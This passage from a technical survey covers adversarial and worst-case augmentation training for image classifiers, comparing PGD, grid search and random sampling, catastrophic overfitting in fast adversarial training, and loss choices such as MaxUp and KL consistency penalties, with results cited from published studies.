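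Wong and Kolter ran a second test on lighting, using about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. They trained networks to name the material at every pixel. Compared with training directly on the photographs, worst-case training raised accuracy under the worst lighting in the set from 27.1% to 35.4%, but lowered accuracy under ordinary changes of lighting from 45.2% to 41.7%.

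A learned set can leave out real changes, and it can include pictures that no real change would produce. Wong and Kolter prove that good training limits the first error, and on CIFAR-10 the closest picture in the set differed from the real corruption by only 0.005 on average. They have no such guarantee for the second error, because a generator that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong at a few codes, which a worst-case search is likely to find. They also prefer a radius that is too large to one that is too small, to avoid leaving out real changes. When they inspected the pictures that the attack found, they judged them to be reasonable corruptions still.

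Pairs are often impossible to collect, since nobody can photograph the same street at the same moment in sunshine and in snow. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, need only two separate collections, one sunny and one snowy. They train an existing image-translation system, MUNIT, to separate what a picture shows from the conditions in which somebody took it. The result is a function G(x, δ) that redraws x under conditions set by δ, a list of two to eight numbers. Three training methods then use G:

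- **MDA** draws k random values of δ and trains on all k pictures.
- **MRT** draws k times and keeps the draw with the highest loss.
- **MAT** takes k gradient steps on δ to raise the loss.

All three methods add the loss on the original image. In the published pseudocode, MRT compares each batch's total loss, so it does not find the worst of k draws for each image. Totals over many images differ little from draw to draw, which may be why MRT and MDA usually scored within two or three points of each other.

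On photographs of street signs in snow, a classifier trained only on clear pictures was right 52.0% of the time, and one trained with PGD in a norm ball 53.0%. MDA reached 74.5% and MAT 72.3%. Gradient search was less consistent on changes of brightness, where it was the best of the three methods on German traffic signs (64.8%, against 48.3% for MDA) and the worst on house numbers (52.2%, against 69.5% for MDA). The model-based methods had an advantage in these tests because their generator had learned from unlabelled pictures of the target conditions, which the two baselines did not receive.

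In one test, G learned only mild snow and the test pictures showed the heaviest snow. MRT scored 70.7%, compared with 60.9% for ordinary training that included labelled pictures of mild snow. In another test, G learned snow from ten ImageNet classes and the classifier had to recognise fifty others. Accuracy in snow rose from 20.9% to 31.1%. This test also included AugMix, an established augmentation method, but the comparison is of little use because AugMix scored about 1% or less on three of the five corruptions, below the 2% expected from guessing among fifty classes.

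Robey, Hassani and Pappas also trained classifiers with unfinished versions of a generator. The earliest version produced noise and gave no benefit, and accuracy rose as the generator improved. They acknowledge that the generator is not guaranteed to produce realistic images. Training it on unpaired data also creates a risk that it will change the label. The generator learns to make one collection of images resemble another as a whole, so if stop signs are more common in the snowy collection, it could improve the match by turning other signs into stop signs. Only MUNIT's separation of content from conditions works against this.

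### When the label does not survive

Hand-written lists fail in more familiar ways. Bouyahia and colleagues mention a 6 that becomes a 9 and a shift that pushes an object out of the frame. Random resized cropping, a standard part of ImageNet training, can do the same to a photograph, because it cuts out a random rectangle and enlarges it to full size. With the usual settings the rectangle may cover as little as 8% of the picture, so a square crop can have sides only 28% as long as the original's. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a graduate in an academic gown. A crop may contain only the mortarboard, which is an ImageNet class of its own, but the network is still trained to label it "academic gown".

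Colour changes are harmless for most objects, but not when colour defines the class. Shifting the hue can make a lemon look like an orange or a red traffic light look green. Kirichenko and colleagues found that random colour changes often increased confusion between classes that differ in colour or texture.

Some copies keep their own label but conflict with another class. A close crop of a car may show only a wheel. It is still part of a car, but it looks like a typical picture from the class "wheel", so the network learns to answer "car" when it sees a wheel. If x_1 shows a car and x_2 a wheel, the same picture belongs to both perturbation sets, U(x_1) and U(x_2), and no classifier can be right on every member of both. Checking each image's copies separately will not reveal this overlap.

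Such errors do more harm in worst-case training than in training on an average. If one copy in 775 has the wrong label, it contributes 1/775 of the weight in an average. But a good classifier has a high loss on that copy because its prediction matches the picture and not the label, so the worst-case step will tend to select that copy and train the network on the wrong answer.

### Classes that lose accuracy

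A drop in accuracy on a few classes can go unnoticed in the average. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, added random crops to the ImageNet training of a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network. They then used the network on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, where accuracy on one class was 70% without crops and 30% with them. On ImageNet itself, accuracy on the class "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46%. Weight decay, which only keeps the network's weights small, also harmed particular classes. It does not alter any picture, so crops that make labels wrong cannot be the whole explanation.

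Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the ImageNet measurement with better test labels from ReaL, a later re-annotation of the test images that accepts several answers where a picture shows several things or two classes overlap. With the original labels, 83 of the 1,000 classes lost more than four points of accuracy under standard cropping. With the ReaL labels, 37 did, and none lost more than 11 points. The barn spider class no longer lost accuracy, as standard cropping gave it its highest score. Some of the remaining losses may be due to chance, because each class has only 50 test images and standard cropping is compared with the best of several crop settings for that class, so the comparison can never show a gain.

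They also sorted the confusions that grew with stronger cropping, leaving out animals because their labels are less reliable. About 53% were between similar objects, such as a frying pan and a wok, and 21% were between things that appear together, such as a gown and a mortarboard. Another 16% were between practically identical classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", so the network's answer was not really wrong. The last 10% were between unrelated things, such as a bath towel and a pillow.

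Balestriero and colleagues tried not cropping the classes that lost accuracy, but this failed. Kirichenko and colleagues explain the failure with the car and wheel classes, where accuracy falls on wheels but the misleading crops come from cars. They therefore looked for classes that the network had begun to predict too often and used milder crops for up to 50 of them. For each class, they chose the crop strength that minimised the sum of its false positives and false negatives. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

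| Cropping during training | All classes | 50 most harmed classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, crops down to 8% of the picture | 76.8 | 53.9 | 78.0 |
| Mild for all classes, down to 60% | 74.7 | 59.1 | 75.5 |
| None for the harmed classes | 76.1 | 43.0 | 77.9 |
| Milder for 50 over-predicted classes | 76.7 | 56.3 | 77.8 |

The last policy gives the harmed classes nearly half the accuracy gain that mild cropping would, and lowers average accuracy by only 0.1 points. Finding the augmentation strengths takes several complete training runs. The policy also relies on error counts that seem to come from the same images used to measure the final accuracies, which would make the result look better than it is.

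*The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) finds that blending two pictures, like cropping, affects classes unevenly, and proposes a search for the augmentation with the least class bias. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) treats the problem as a two-player game and reports that, on five datasets, this approach reduces how much augmentation widens the range of class accuracies.

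Training against a norm ball can also widen the differences in error between classes. In *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet against l_inf changes of up to 0.03. Compared with ordinary training, this raised the average error on unchanged images from 20.9% to 32.2%, and the standard deviation of the error across classes from 15.7 to 17.8 points. They then gave the network extra outputs for identifying the alteration, so that it would learn to distinguish the alteration from the object. This reduced the standard deviation to 16.8 points, which is still higher than with ordinary training.

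### Checking the list

An augmentation set relies on the judgement of whoever writes the list that every transformation, at every allowed strength, preserves the label of every image in the dataset. If the set is learned, that judgement depends on whoever collected the images and on a generator whose outputs nobody can review in full.

People can check the changes directly by labeling a random sample of copies. If all n copies in the sample keep their label, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 300 copies with no label changes put the rate below 1%. That may be enough for training on the average loss over copies. In a set of 775 copies, however, a 1% rate means nearly eight wrong labels per image, and the worst-case step may pick any of them. Showing with the same confidence that the expected number is below one per image takes about 2,300 sampled copies with no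 failures.

Reviewers can save effort by labelling the copies that the worst-case step selects, as Bartoldson and colleagues did with attacked images in a norm ball. The network learns from these copies, and wrong labels are probably concentrated among them. A strong vision model could label many more copies than people can, though it may make some of the same mistakes as the network in training.

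Reviewing augmented copies one at a time would still miss a crop that fairly depicts both a car and a wheel. To catch such cases, Kirichenko and colleagues recommend training a second network with milder augmentation and comparing the two networks' false positives and false negatives for each class. This requires another training run and good test labels. With ImageNet's original labels, cropping would have appeared to cause a drop in accuracy on barn spiders that was not confirmed with better labels.

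## Finding the worst change: gradient ascent, full search and random sampling

Robust training searches the perturbation set for the member with the highest loss, for every image in every batch. A norm ball has far too many members to try, so PGD follows gradients towards a high loss. With a finite augmentation set, a program can compute the loss on every augmented copy or on a few drawn at random.

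### Following the gradient inside a norm ball

PGD needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. A forward pass runs the image through the network and yields the scores and the loss. A backward pass then works back through the layers and yields, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) writes one PGD step on an l_inf ball as

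x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α × sign(g_t) ),

where g_t is the gradient at the current image x_t, α is the step size and Π is the return to the ball. Each pixel value moves up or down by α, depending on the sign of its gradient.

Suppose a pixel has brightness 100 on the 0 to 255 scale and ε is 8, so its brightness may range from 92 to 108. The attack usually begins at a random point in the ball, say 105 for this pixel. If the gradient stays positive, steps of 2 take the pixel to 107 and then to 109, which Π clips to 108. The pixel stays there until its gradient changes sign.

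For a linear classifier, a single step of size ε would be enough, because the gradient is the same everywhere. In a neural network the gradient changes from point to point, so PGD takes small steps and recomputes it after each one. It can still end at a local maximum, where the loss is higher than at nearby points but may be lower than elsewhere in the ball.

Mądry and colleagues checked whether PGD gets stuck at poor local maxima by starting it from 100,000 random points in the balls around a few MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many different maxima, about as far apart as random points in the ball, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjecture from this that no attack relying only on gradients will do much better than PGD. They do not rule out an isolated maximum with a much higher loss, so a low loss under PGD is good evidence, but not proof, that the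 loss is low throughout the ball.

### Trying every copy

Full enumeration runs all k copies through the network and keeps the one with the highest loss. It needs only the network's outputs, so it also works on classifiers that the tester can query but not inspect, and on transformations without a useful derivative. Because it finds the exact worst case in the list, it can also verify robustness to the listed copies. A test can stop at the first misclassified copy, since one failure is enough to count the image as not robust, but training has to check the whole list to find the highest loss.

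Full search finds the worst change only among the settings it lists, so it can miss worse ones in between. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, compared the 775-point grid of rotations and shifts with a grid of 7,500 points over the same range. For networks with worst-of-10 training, the finer grid lowered accuracy from 70.4% to 68.3% on CIFAR-10, from 38.2% to 36.0% on CIFAR-100, and by half a point on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. The coarse grid overstates robustness over the continuous range, but not by much on these small images. The error could be larger on photographs, where the grid leaves wider gaps.

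### Drawing a few copies

Worst-of-k also needs only outputs. Its success depends on p, the share of the set that fools the network on a given image. One draw misses with probability 1 − p, so the chance that at least one of k independent draws succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Share of the set that fools the network | Chance of a hit in 10 draws | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 89% | 14 |
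| 1 in 20 | 40% | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 299 |
| 1 in 775 | 1.3% | 2,321 |

The number of draws in the last column is roughly 3/p. In the bottom row it exceeds the size of the grid, because independent draws repeat some copies and miss others. On a finite list, random sampling needs fewer draws than a full search to have a 95% chance of finding a member that fools the network only if the list contains more than about three such members.

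Classifying ten randomly drawn changes correctly is weak evidence of robustness. A network that fails on 26% of the perturbation set would still get all ten right about 5% of the time.

Missing a high-loss copy does less harm in training, because each pass through the data uses new draws. If one copy in a hundred has a high loss, worst-of-10 has a 9.6% chance of finding one on each pass, so over 100 passes it would train on such a copy about ten times. Ordinary augmentation, which draws one copy per pass, would do so about once. These figures assume that the share of high-loss copies stays the same, but in practice the network changes as it learns from them.

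### What each search costs

By a common rule of thumb, a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass. If a forward pass is one unit, an ordinary training step takes 3 units per image. Each PGD step needs both passes, so ten steps take 30 units, and the training step on the result adds 3. Worst-of-k takes k units for the search and 3 for training on the selected copy.

| Worst-case step | Units per image | Cost relative to ordinary training |
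|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| One gradient step | 6 | 2 |
| Worst-of-10 | 13 | 4.3 |
| PGD, ten steps | 33 | 11 |
| Worst-of-299 | 302 | 101 |
| Full grid of 775 copies | 778 | 259 |

Measured times agree well with the gradient rows. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) timed one pass through CIFAR-10 at 25.4 seconds with a single gradient step and 104.9 seconds with seven-step PGD. The ratio is 4.1, compared with 4 expected from the count.

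Engstrom and colleagues put worst-of-10 training at roughly six times the computation of ordinary training, counting ten forward passes and one backward pass instead of one of each. If both kinds of pass take the same computation, the ratio is 11 to 2, or 5.5. If a backward pass takes twice as much as a forward pass, the ratio is 12 to 3, or 4, and running the selected copy forward again raises it to 4.3.

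Neither estimate includes the time to make the copies. This may be why going from ten draws to twenty about tripled training time in Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml's experiments, rather than increasing it by the factor of 1.8 expected from the count. The extra draws raised grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than one percentage point in both methods they tried.

Searching a finite set therefore takes little compute only if the set is small. By this count, a full search of up to 30 copies takes no more compute than ten-step PGD, but a full search of the 775-point grid takes about 24 times as much. Worst-of-10 takes little compute because it tries only ten copies, whether it draws them from a finite set or a continuous range of angles. A computer with enough memory can also process all the random copies at once, while each PGD step has to wait for the one before.

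### Three searches on the same rotations and shifts

Engstrom and colleagues tried gradient ascent, random sampling and a full grid on their set of rotations and shifts. They rotate an image about its centre by an angle θ, then shift it by δu and δv pixels. A pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre, moves to

u' = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu
v' = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv.

Rotations can be up to 30 degrees. Shifts can be up to 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and up to 24 pixels on ImageNet images, which are 299 pixels wide here. The new positions usually fall between pixels, so the program interpolates brightness from the nearest ones. It fills the empty corners with black. Interpolation also lets the program compute how the loss changes with θ, δu and δv, which gradient ascent requires.

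The gradient attack starts from random settings and takes 200 steps, each 1% of the allowed range. Worst-of-10 tries ten random settings, and grid search tries all 775 settings on the grid. The table shows the percentage of test images that each network still classified correctly.

| Dataset and training | Unchanged images | One random transformation | Gradient attack | Worst-of-10 | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
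| MNIST, standard | 99.31 | 94.23 | 79.84 | 73.32 | 26.02 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.62 | 60.93 | 62.69 | 20.13 | 2.80 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD in an l_inf ball | 80.21 | 58.33 | 33.24 | 19.38 | 6.02 |
| CIFAR-10, random augmentation | 90.02 | 90.92 | 85.92 | 79.92 | 58.90 |
| ImageNet, standard | 75.96 | 63.39 | 63.12 | 47.83 | 31.42 |
| ImageNet, random augmentation | 65.96 | 68.60 | 66.05 | 50.62 | 32.90 |

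Taking 200 gradient steps lowered the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy slightly less than a single random transformation did. The gradient attack did not lower the accuracy of the ImageNet network trained with random augmentation below its accuracy on unchanged images. The 200 steps required 600 units of computation, compared with 775 for the whole grid and 10 for ten random draws.

Some images fail under many transformations and others under very few. One random transformation fools the standard CIFAR-10 network on 39% of images. If every image had the same 39% chance of failing, ten draws would leave only 0.7% of images correctly classified, but they left 20.13%. Engstrom and colleagues found the same unevenness when they counted failures for each image: most images had few damaging transformations, but a sizeable minority failed on a fifth of the grid or more.

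Random sampling also becomes a weaker test as the network improves. For the standard CIFAR-10 network, worst-of-10 sampling found 82% as many failures as the grid. For the network trained with random augmentation, it found only 49% as many, because the remaining failures were rarer and so harder to hit. That network's measured robust accuracy was 80% with ten random draws, compared with 59% with the grid.

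Searching rotations and shifts separately would take only 31 + 25 = 56 trials, but would miss the worst combinations. The standard CIFAR-10 network had 24.71% accuracy under the worst rotation alone, 66.17% under the worst shift alone and 2.80% under the worst combination found. On ImageNet, accuracy was 44.98% for rotation alone, 60.42% for shift alone and 31.42% for the two combined.

Rotating or shifting a picture can cut off content at its edges, which might explain some of the failures, so Engstrom and colleagues repeated the test with a black border wide enough to keep everything in view. Grid accuracy was still only 6.55% on CIFAR-10 and 15.38% on ImageNet.

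### Why the gradient misleads

When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift, they found many local maxima, most of them low. Gradient ascent climbs the nearest one and stops. On MNIST they saw fewer maxima but large flat areas, where the gradient is close to zero and gives little indication of which way to move. The angles at which a network misclassifies an image also form separate intervals, so it may be wrong at 12 degrees, right at 15 and wrong again at 20.

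This contrasts with the l_inf ball, where Mądry and colleagues found that nearly all maxima were about equally high. Engstrom and colleagues think the small number of settings is part of the reason. With only three settings, ascent has few ways around a dip in the loss, while in a CIFAR-10 ball it can change 3,072 values independently. Having so few settings also makes a grid search practical, since a grid over even ten pixel values with five levels each would have nearly ten million points.

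Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml confirmed that the gradient attack is weak. One CIFAR-10 network had 89.9% accuracy against gradient search over rotations and shifts, but 69.7% against grid search. Oddly, the same gradient search worked well for training.

### Training against rotations and shifts

Engstrom and colleagues then compared training methods. The table gives grid accuracy in per cent. "Wider range" means training with rotations of up to 40 degrees and shifts about a third larger than those in the test.

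| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.02 | 2.80 | 31.42 |
| Standard without random crops | – | 1.86 | 16.52 |
| PGD in an l_inf ball | 1.20 | 6.02 | – |
| Random augmentation | 95.79 | 58.90 | 32.90 |
| Random augmentation, wider range | 96.95 | 61.69 | 33.86 |
| Worst-of-10 | 97.32 | 69.17 | 52.76 |
| Worst-of-10, wider range | 97.88 | 71.15 | 50.23 |

On CIFAR-10, as on MNIST, training against perturbations in an l_inf ball gave almost no protection against rotations and shifts. When an attacker combined these transformations with an l_inf perturbation, accuracy fell by roughly the sum of the drops each caused alone, which suggests that the two kinds of robustness are largely separate.

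On MNIST, random augmentation came within two points of worst-of-10, a much smaller gap than on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Widening the range in worst-of-10 training improved results slightly on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but lowered them by 2.5 points on ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues expect a more reliable search during training to improve results further, but the computation required rises quickly with the number of draws.

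They also tried voting at test time, where the program classifies several slightly rotated and shifted copies of the image and returns the most common answer. Each classification therefore takes several forward passes. Together with worst-of-10 training, voting raised grid accuracy to as much as 81.52% on CIFAR-10 and 56.45% on ImageNet. However, it lowered the standard CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy from 92.62% to 80.37%, so it suits only networks that already handle transformed images.

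The gains depend on details that a person would hardly consider part of the transformation, such as how to fill the corners that a rotation leaves empty. A description such as "rotate by up to 30 degrees" doesn't specify this. Engstrom and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network on random transformations with black corners. Its grid accuracy was 59.87% on test images with black corners, but 40.55% when the corners were filled with a mirror image of the picture. Training with both fillings gave 56.95% with black corners and 52.60% with mirrored ones.

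### Making the norm ball cheap

The worst-case step on a norm ball can also take little compute. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014, takes a single step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. By the count above, training on its output takes twice as much compute as ordinary training. With the same compute, worst-of-k could try only three random copies.

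Researchers long dismissed FGSM training because multi-step attacks defeated the resulting networks. Wong and colleagues found that it works with a small change, in which the attack starts from a random point in the ball, takes one step and clips the result. They tested networks with a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts. The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255.

| Training attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
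|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the original image | 8/255 | 85.18 | 0.00 |
| One step from a random point | 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 |
| One step from a random point | 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| One step from a random point | 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 |
| Seven-step PGD | – | 82.46 | 50.69 |

The best single-step network came within five percentage points of PGD training in accuracy under attack. Wong and colleagues reached 45% with single-step training in about six minutes on one graphics card, while the original PGD recipe took more than 80 hours on the same hardware. Most of the speedup came from a better learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic. PGD training took only 17.5 minutes with the same improvements, so using a single step made training just under three times faster.

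### Catastrophic overfitting

The two zeros in the table result from what Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting. A network that has been gaining robustness suddenly loses all of it, often within one pass through the data. It still resists the single-step attack used in training, so the trainer won't notice the loss without also testing with a stronger attack.

The collapse is possible because a single step tests the loss at only one point in the ball, so the network can lower the loss there and leave it high elsewhere. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a collapsed network by varying the size of the single step. The network's accuracy dropped sharply for a change of 2/255 but stayed high for 6/255. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the effect to a backdoor, a hidden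 pattern that triggers a particular response. On this view, the network has learned to recognise the attack's pattern instead of the object.

Wong and colleagues attribute the benefit of a random start to variety. Without a random start, the attack shifts almost every pixel value by exactly ε up or down, and the network never trains on anything in between. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, argue instead that a random start makes the change shorter on average, and the gradient approximates the loss better over short distances. With a uniform random start and a step of ε, the typical l_2 length is about 18% below the maximum. A step of 2ε from a random start always ends at the edge of the ball, which removes both the variety and the shortening, so the second zero in the table is consistent with both explanations. To test them separately,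 Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with a modified ten-step PGD. It reached 50.64% accuracy under attack, about the same as with ordinary ten-step PGD, and they concluded that variety was not crucial.

A random start does not reliably prevent the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it fails at larger values of ε. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, found that it delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10 from about epoch 20 to epoch 70, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. Wong and colleagues' short training schedule may therefore have ended before the collapse could occur.

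*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) examines the event more closely. The network's validation accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% at the end of one epoch to 0.5% at the end of the next. Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the single-step and PGD directions, which is 1 for identical directions, fell from 0.82 to zero. The single-step attack no longer pointed towards a high loss, so the network was in effect training on harmless changes.

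Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed about 70% of the robustness. Minimising the training loss therefore does little to move the collapsed weights back towards the robust ones.

### Current remedies

The simplest remedy is to test the network on a small batch with PGD after each epoch and stop training when accuracy drops. With this check, a network trained with single-step attacks and no random start kept 38.86% accuracy under attack, but its clean accuracy was only 71.14% because training ended so early.

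Other remedies change the attack or the loss. N-FGSM starts from stronger noise. GradAlign penalises differences between the gradients at neighbouring points, and NuAT penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images. LIET removes label information during training. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty methods using the same networks, training schedule and data. The table shows the average accuracy of some of them, in per cent, under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255.

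| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5 | 26.9 | 19.8 | 117 |
| Single step, no remedy | 37.3 | 16.6 | 14.9 | 33 |
| Random start | 43.1 | 21.4 | 16.3 | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8 | 24.9 | 18.8 | 32 |
| GradAlign | 48.0 | 25.4 | 17.9 | 94 |
| NuAT | 50.1 | 14.4 | 10.2 | 49 |
| LIET | 50.0 | 26.6 | 19.9 | 43 |

LIET comes within half a point of PGD on all three datasets and takes well under half the time. NuAT is the best of the fast methods on CIFAR-10 but falls far behind on the other two datasets. ELLE, which encourages a locally linear loss, averaged 32.5% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25 points over three runs, so its success depended largely on the random seed.

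The benchmark also makes unstable methods look better than they are in practice, because Pan and Yao keep the weights from the epoch with the best PGD accuracy on validation images. This amounts to early stopping, and it is why single-step training with no remedy can score 37.3% instead of zero. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports the same effect on CIFAR-100, where one setting of its own method collapsed late in training, after the epoch that the benchmark's rules select. The paper recommends a different setting for that dataset.

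A fast method loses much of its advantage if users must retune it for each dataset. Teymourian and colleagues tested several fast methods on PathMNIST, a collection of medical tissue images, using settings that had worked elsewhere. N-FGSM had 1.90% accuracy under AutoAttack. Their own method, SORA, had 35.54% with the same settings they used for it on every other dataset.

SORA adjusts the step size to the curvature of the loss. Let g be the pixel gradient before the step, g' the gradient after it and p the sign of g. If the loss is linear, the gradient does not change and the ratio p · g' / ||g||_1 equals 1. The ratio usually falls as the loss becomes more curved. SORA keeps a running average v of this ratio and sets the largest step for the next batch to

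min( 2ε, 0.02 / (1 − v) ).

At ε = 8/255, the step starts to shrink when v drops below about 0.68. Each pixel value then moves by a random amount between zero and this maximum. Ordinary training already computes almost all of g' when it updates the weights, so the adjustment adds very little computation. On CIFAR-10 the step stayed at its maximum nearly all the time, but on PathMNIST it changed constantly. Without the adjustment, accuracy under ten-step PGD on PathMNIST fell from 45.56% to 17.23%.

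Pan keeps the attack unchanged and resets the weights to their running average when validation accuracy under PGD falls more than 8 points below its best. The base method penalises differences between clean and attacked outputs, and without the reset it collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs. With the reset, four runs averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, nearly the same as PGD training, and took about half the time. In one run, a limit of 8 points gave a final accuracy of 50.61%, but with a limit of 10 the reset came one epoch later, when the averaged weights had already deteriorated, and accuracy ended at 7.94%.

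The reset failed for plain FGSM training, where the average drifts along with the weights. One collapsed run of the base method also kept a high validation score while its robustness on test images disappeared, so that score would not have triggered a reset. Four runs are also too few to rule out a high collapse rate. A method that collapses half the time would complete all four without collapsing in about one case in sixteen, and Pan puts the highest collapse rate consistent with the result at 53%.

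## What to do with the worst change: maximum, average or agreement

After the search, the trainer has one or more changed copies of an image and has to turn their losses into a single number to minimise. Ordinary augmentation takes the average, and worst-case augmentation takes the maximum. The trainer can add a consistency penalty to either one, which measures how much the network's output for a copy differs from its output for the original. The penalty is useless on its own because it does not use the label, and a network that gives the same output for every image has a penalty of zero.

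These measures can rank two networks differently. Suppose an image has four copies. Network A gives the true label a probability of 0.9 on three of them and 0.1 on the fourth. Network B gives it 0.4 on all four, more than it gives any other class. Cross-entropy is −log p, so A's losses are 0.11, 0.11, 0.11 and 2.30, while B's are all 0.92. A has the lower average loss (0.65 against 0.92), but B has the lower maximum (0.92 against 2.30) and the more consistent outputs. B also classifies all four correctly, while A gets the fourth wrong.

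### Training on the maximum

In MaxUp, Gong and colleagues train only on the worst of m random copies of each image. The other copies need no backward pass, because the gradient of a maximum is the gradient of its largest member. If a forward pass is one unit of computation, MaxUp uses m + 3 units per image, while averaging over the same copies uses 3m. With four copies, MaxUp uses 7 units and averaging uses 12.

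Their derivation for small Gaussian noise shows that the maximum adds a penalty on the size of g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, while the average does not. To a linear approximation, the expected maximum over m noise draws z_1 to z_m with standard deviation σ is

E[ max over i of loss(x + z_i) ] ≈ loss(x) + c_m × σ × ||g||_2.

Here c_m is the expected maximum of m independent draws from a standard Gaussian. It is 0 for one draw, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty.

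An l_2 ball of radius ε gives the same formula with ε in place of c_m × σ, because the most damaging small step points along g. With σ = 0.25 and ten copies, MaxUp therefore resembles adversarial training in an l_2 ball of radius 0.38. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is much farther from the original, at a distance of 13.9, but the noise is almost entirely perpendicular to g. The linear approximation may also be poor at such distances.

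Gong and colleagues tested the Gaussian case with randomised smoothing, in which a classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. The vote shares give a radius within which no l_2 change to the image alters that label. At a radius of 0.25, training on random noisy copies gave certified correct labels on 60% of CIFAR-10 test images, while MaxUp and a PGD-based method both gave 74%. At a radius of 2, the figures were 10% for random copies, 19% for PGD and 22% for MaxUp.

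The derivation does not cover Cutout, which blanks out a random square. MaxUp with Cutout still improved clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a smaller and a larger network. Each figure is the mean of five runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points.

| Copies per image | ResNet-110 | WideResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
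| 1 (ordinary augmentation) | 73.64 | 81.59 |
| 4 | 75.26 | 81.82 |
| 10 | 75.19 | 82.48 |
| 20 | 74.37 | 82.43 |

The smaller network gains 1.6 points with four copies but loses more than half of that gain with twenty. Gong and colleagues recommend more copies for larger networks. The gain may shrink because the worst of twenty squares is more likely to hide the object completely, so the label no longer fits the picture.

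The gains were smaller on ImageNet, where MaxUp raised the accuracy of a ResNet-101 from 79.83% to 80.26% and that of the largest network from 85.57% to 85.80%. These runs fine-tuned already trained networks, so the extra epochs may account for part of the gains.

Averaging over copies can also make a network smoother in a different way. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, consider how far a network's weights can move before its loss rises. They prove that the most fragile network with zero loss on the augmented data tolerates at least as large a move as the most fragile network with zero loss on the original data. The proof requires the random copies to cover a small ball around each image, which Gaussian noise does. Rotations and shifts change an image in only three ways, so they cannot cover a ball, and neither can a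 finite list of copies.

### Adding a penalty for disagreement

Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml minimise

loss + λ × R,

where R is the penalty and λ sets its weight. They compute the loss on the original, on the changed copy or on both. For R, one choice is the squared l_2 distance between the two sets of logits, the scores that a network converts into probabilities. Another is the KL divergence, the sum over classes of p × log(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities for the copy and the original. It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

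Adversarial training is a special case of this formula. If R is the increase in loss from the original to the worst copy and λ is 1, the total is the loss on the worst copy. Minimising it requires the network to give the true label a high probability on the worst copy, but not to produce the same output for the original and the worst copy. The KL and l_2 penalties also increase when the network divides the remaining probability among the wrong classes differently for the two images.

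The experiments used Engstrom and colleagues' range of rotations and shifts on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the house-number dataset. The table shows clean and grid accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, grid | SVHN, clean | SVHN, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.11 | 9.52 | 95.48 | 18.85 |
| Random copy | 89.93 | 58.29 | 93.97 | 82.60 |
| Random copy, KL penalty | 89.33 | 73.50 | 96.16 | 90.69 |
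| Worst-of-10 | 91.76 | 71.17 | 96.03 | 90.35 |
| Worst-of-10 and original | 93.44 | 68.14 | 96.56 | 88.83 |
| Worst-of-10, KL penalty | 90.41 | 77.47 | 96.13 | 92.71 |

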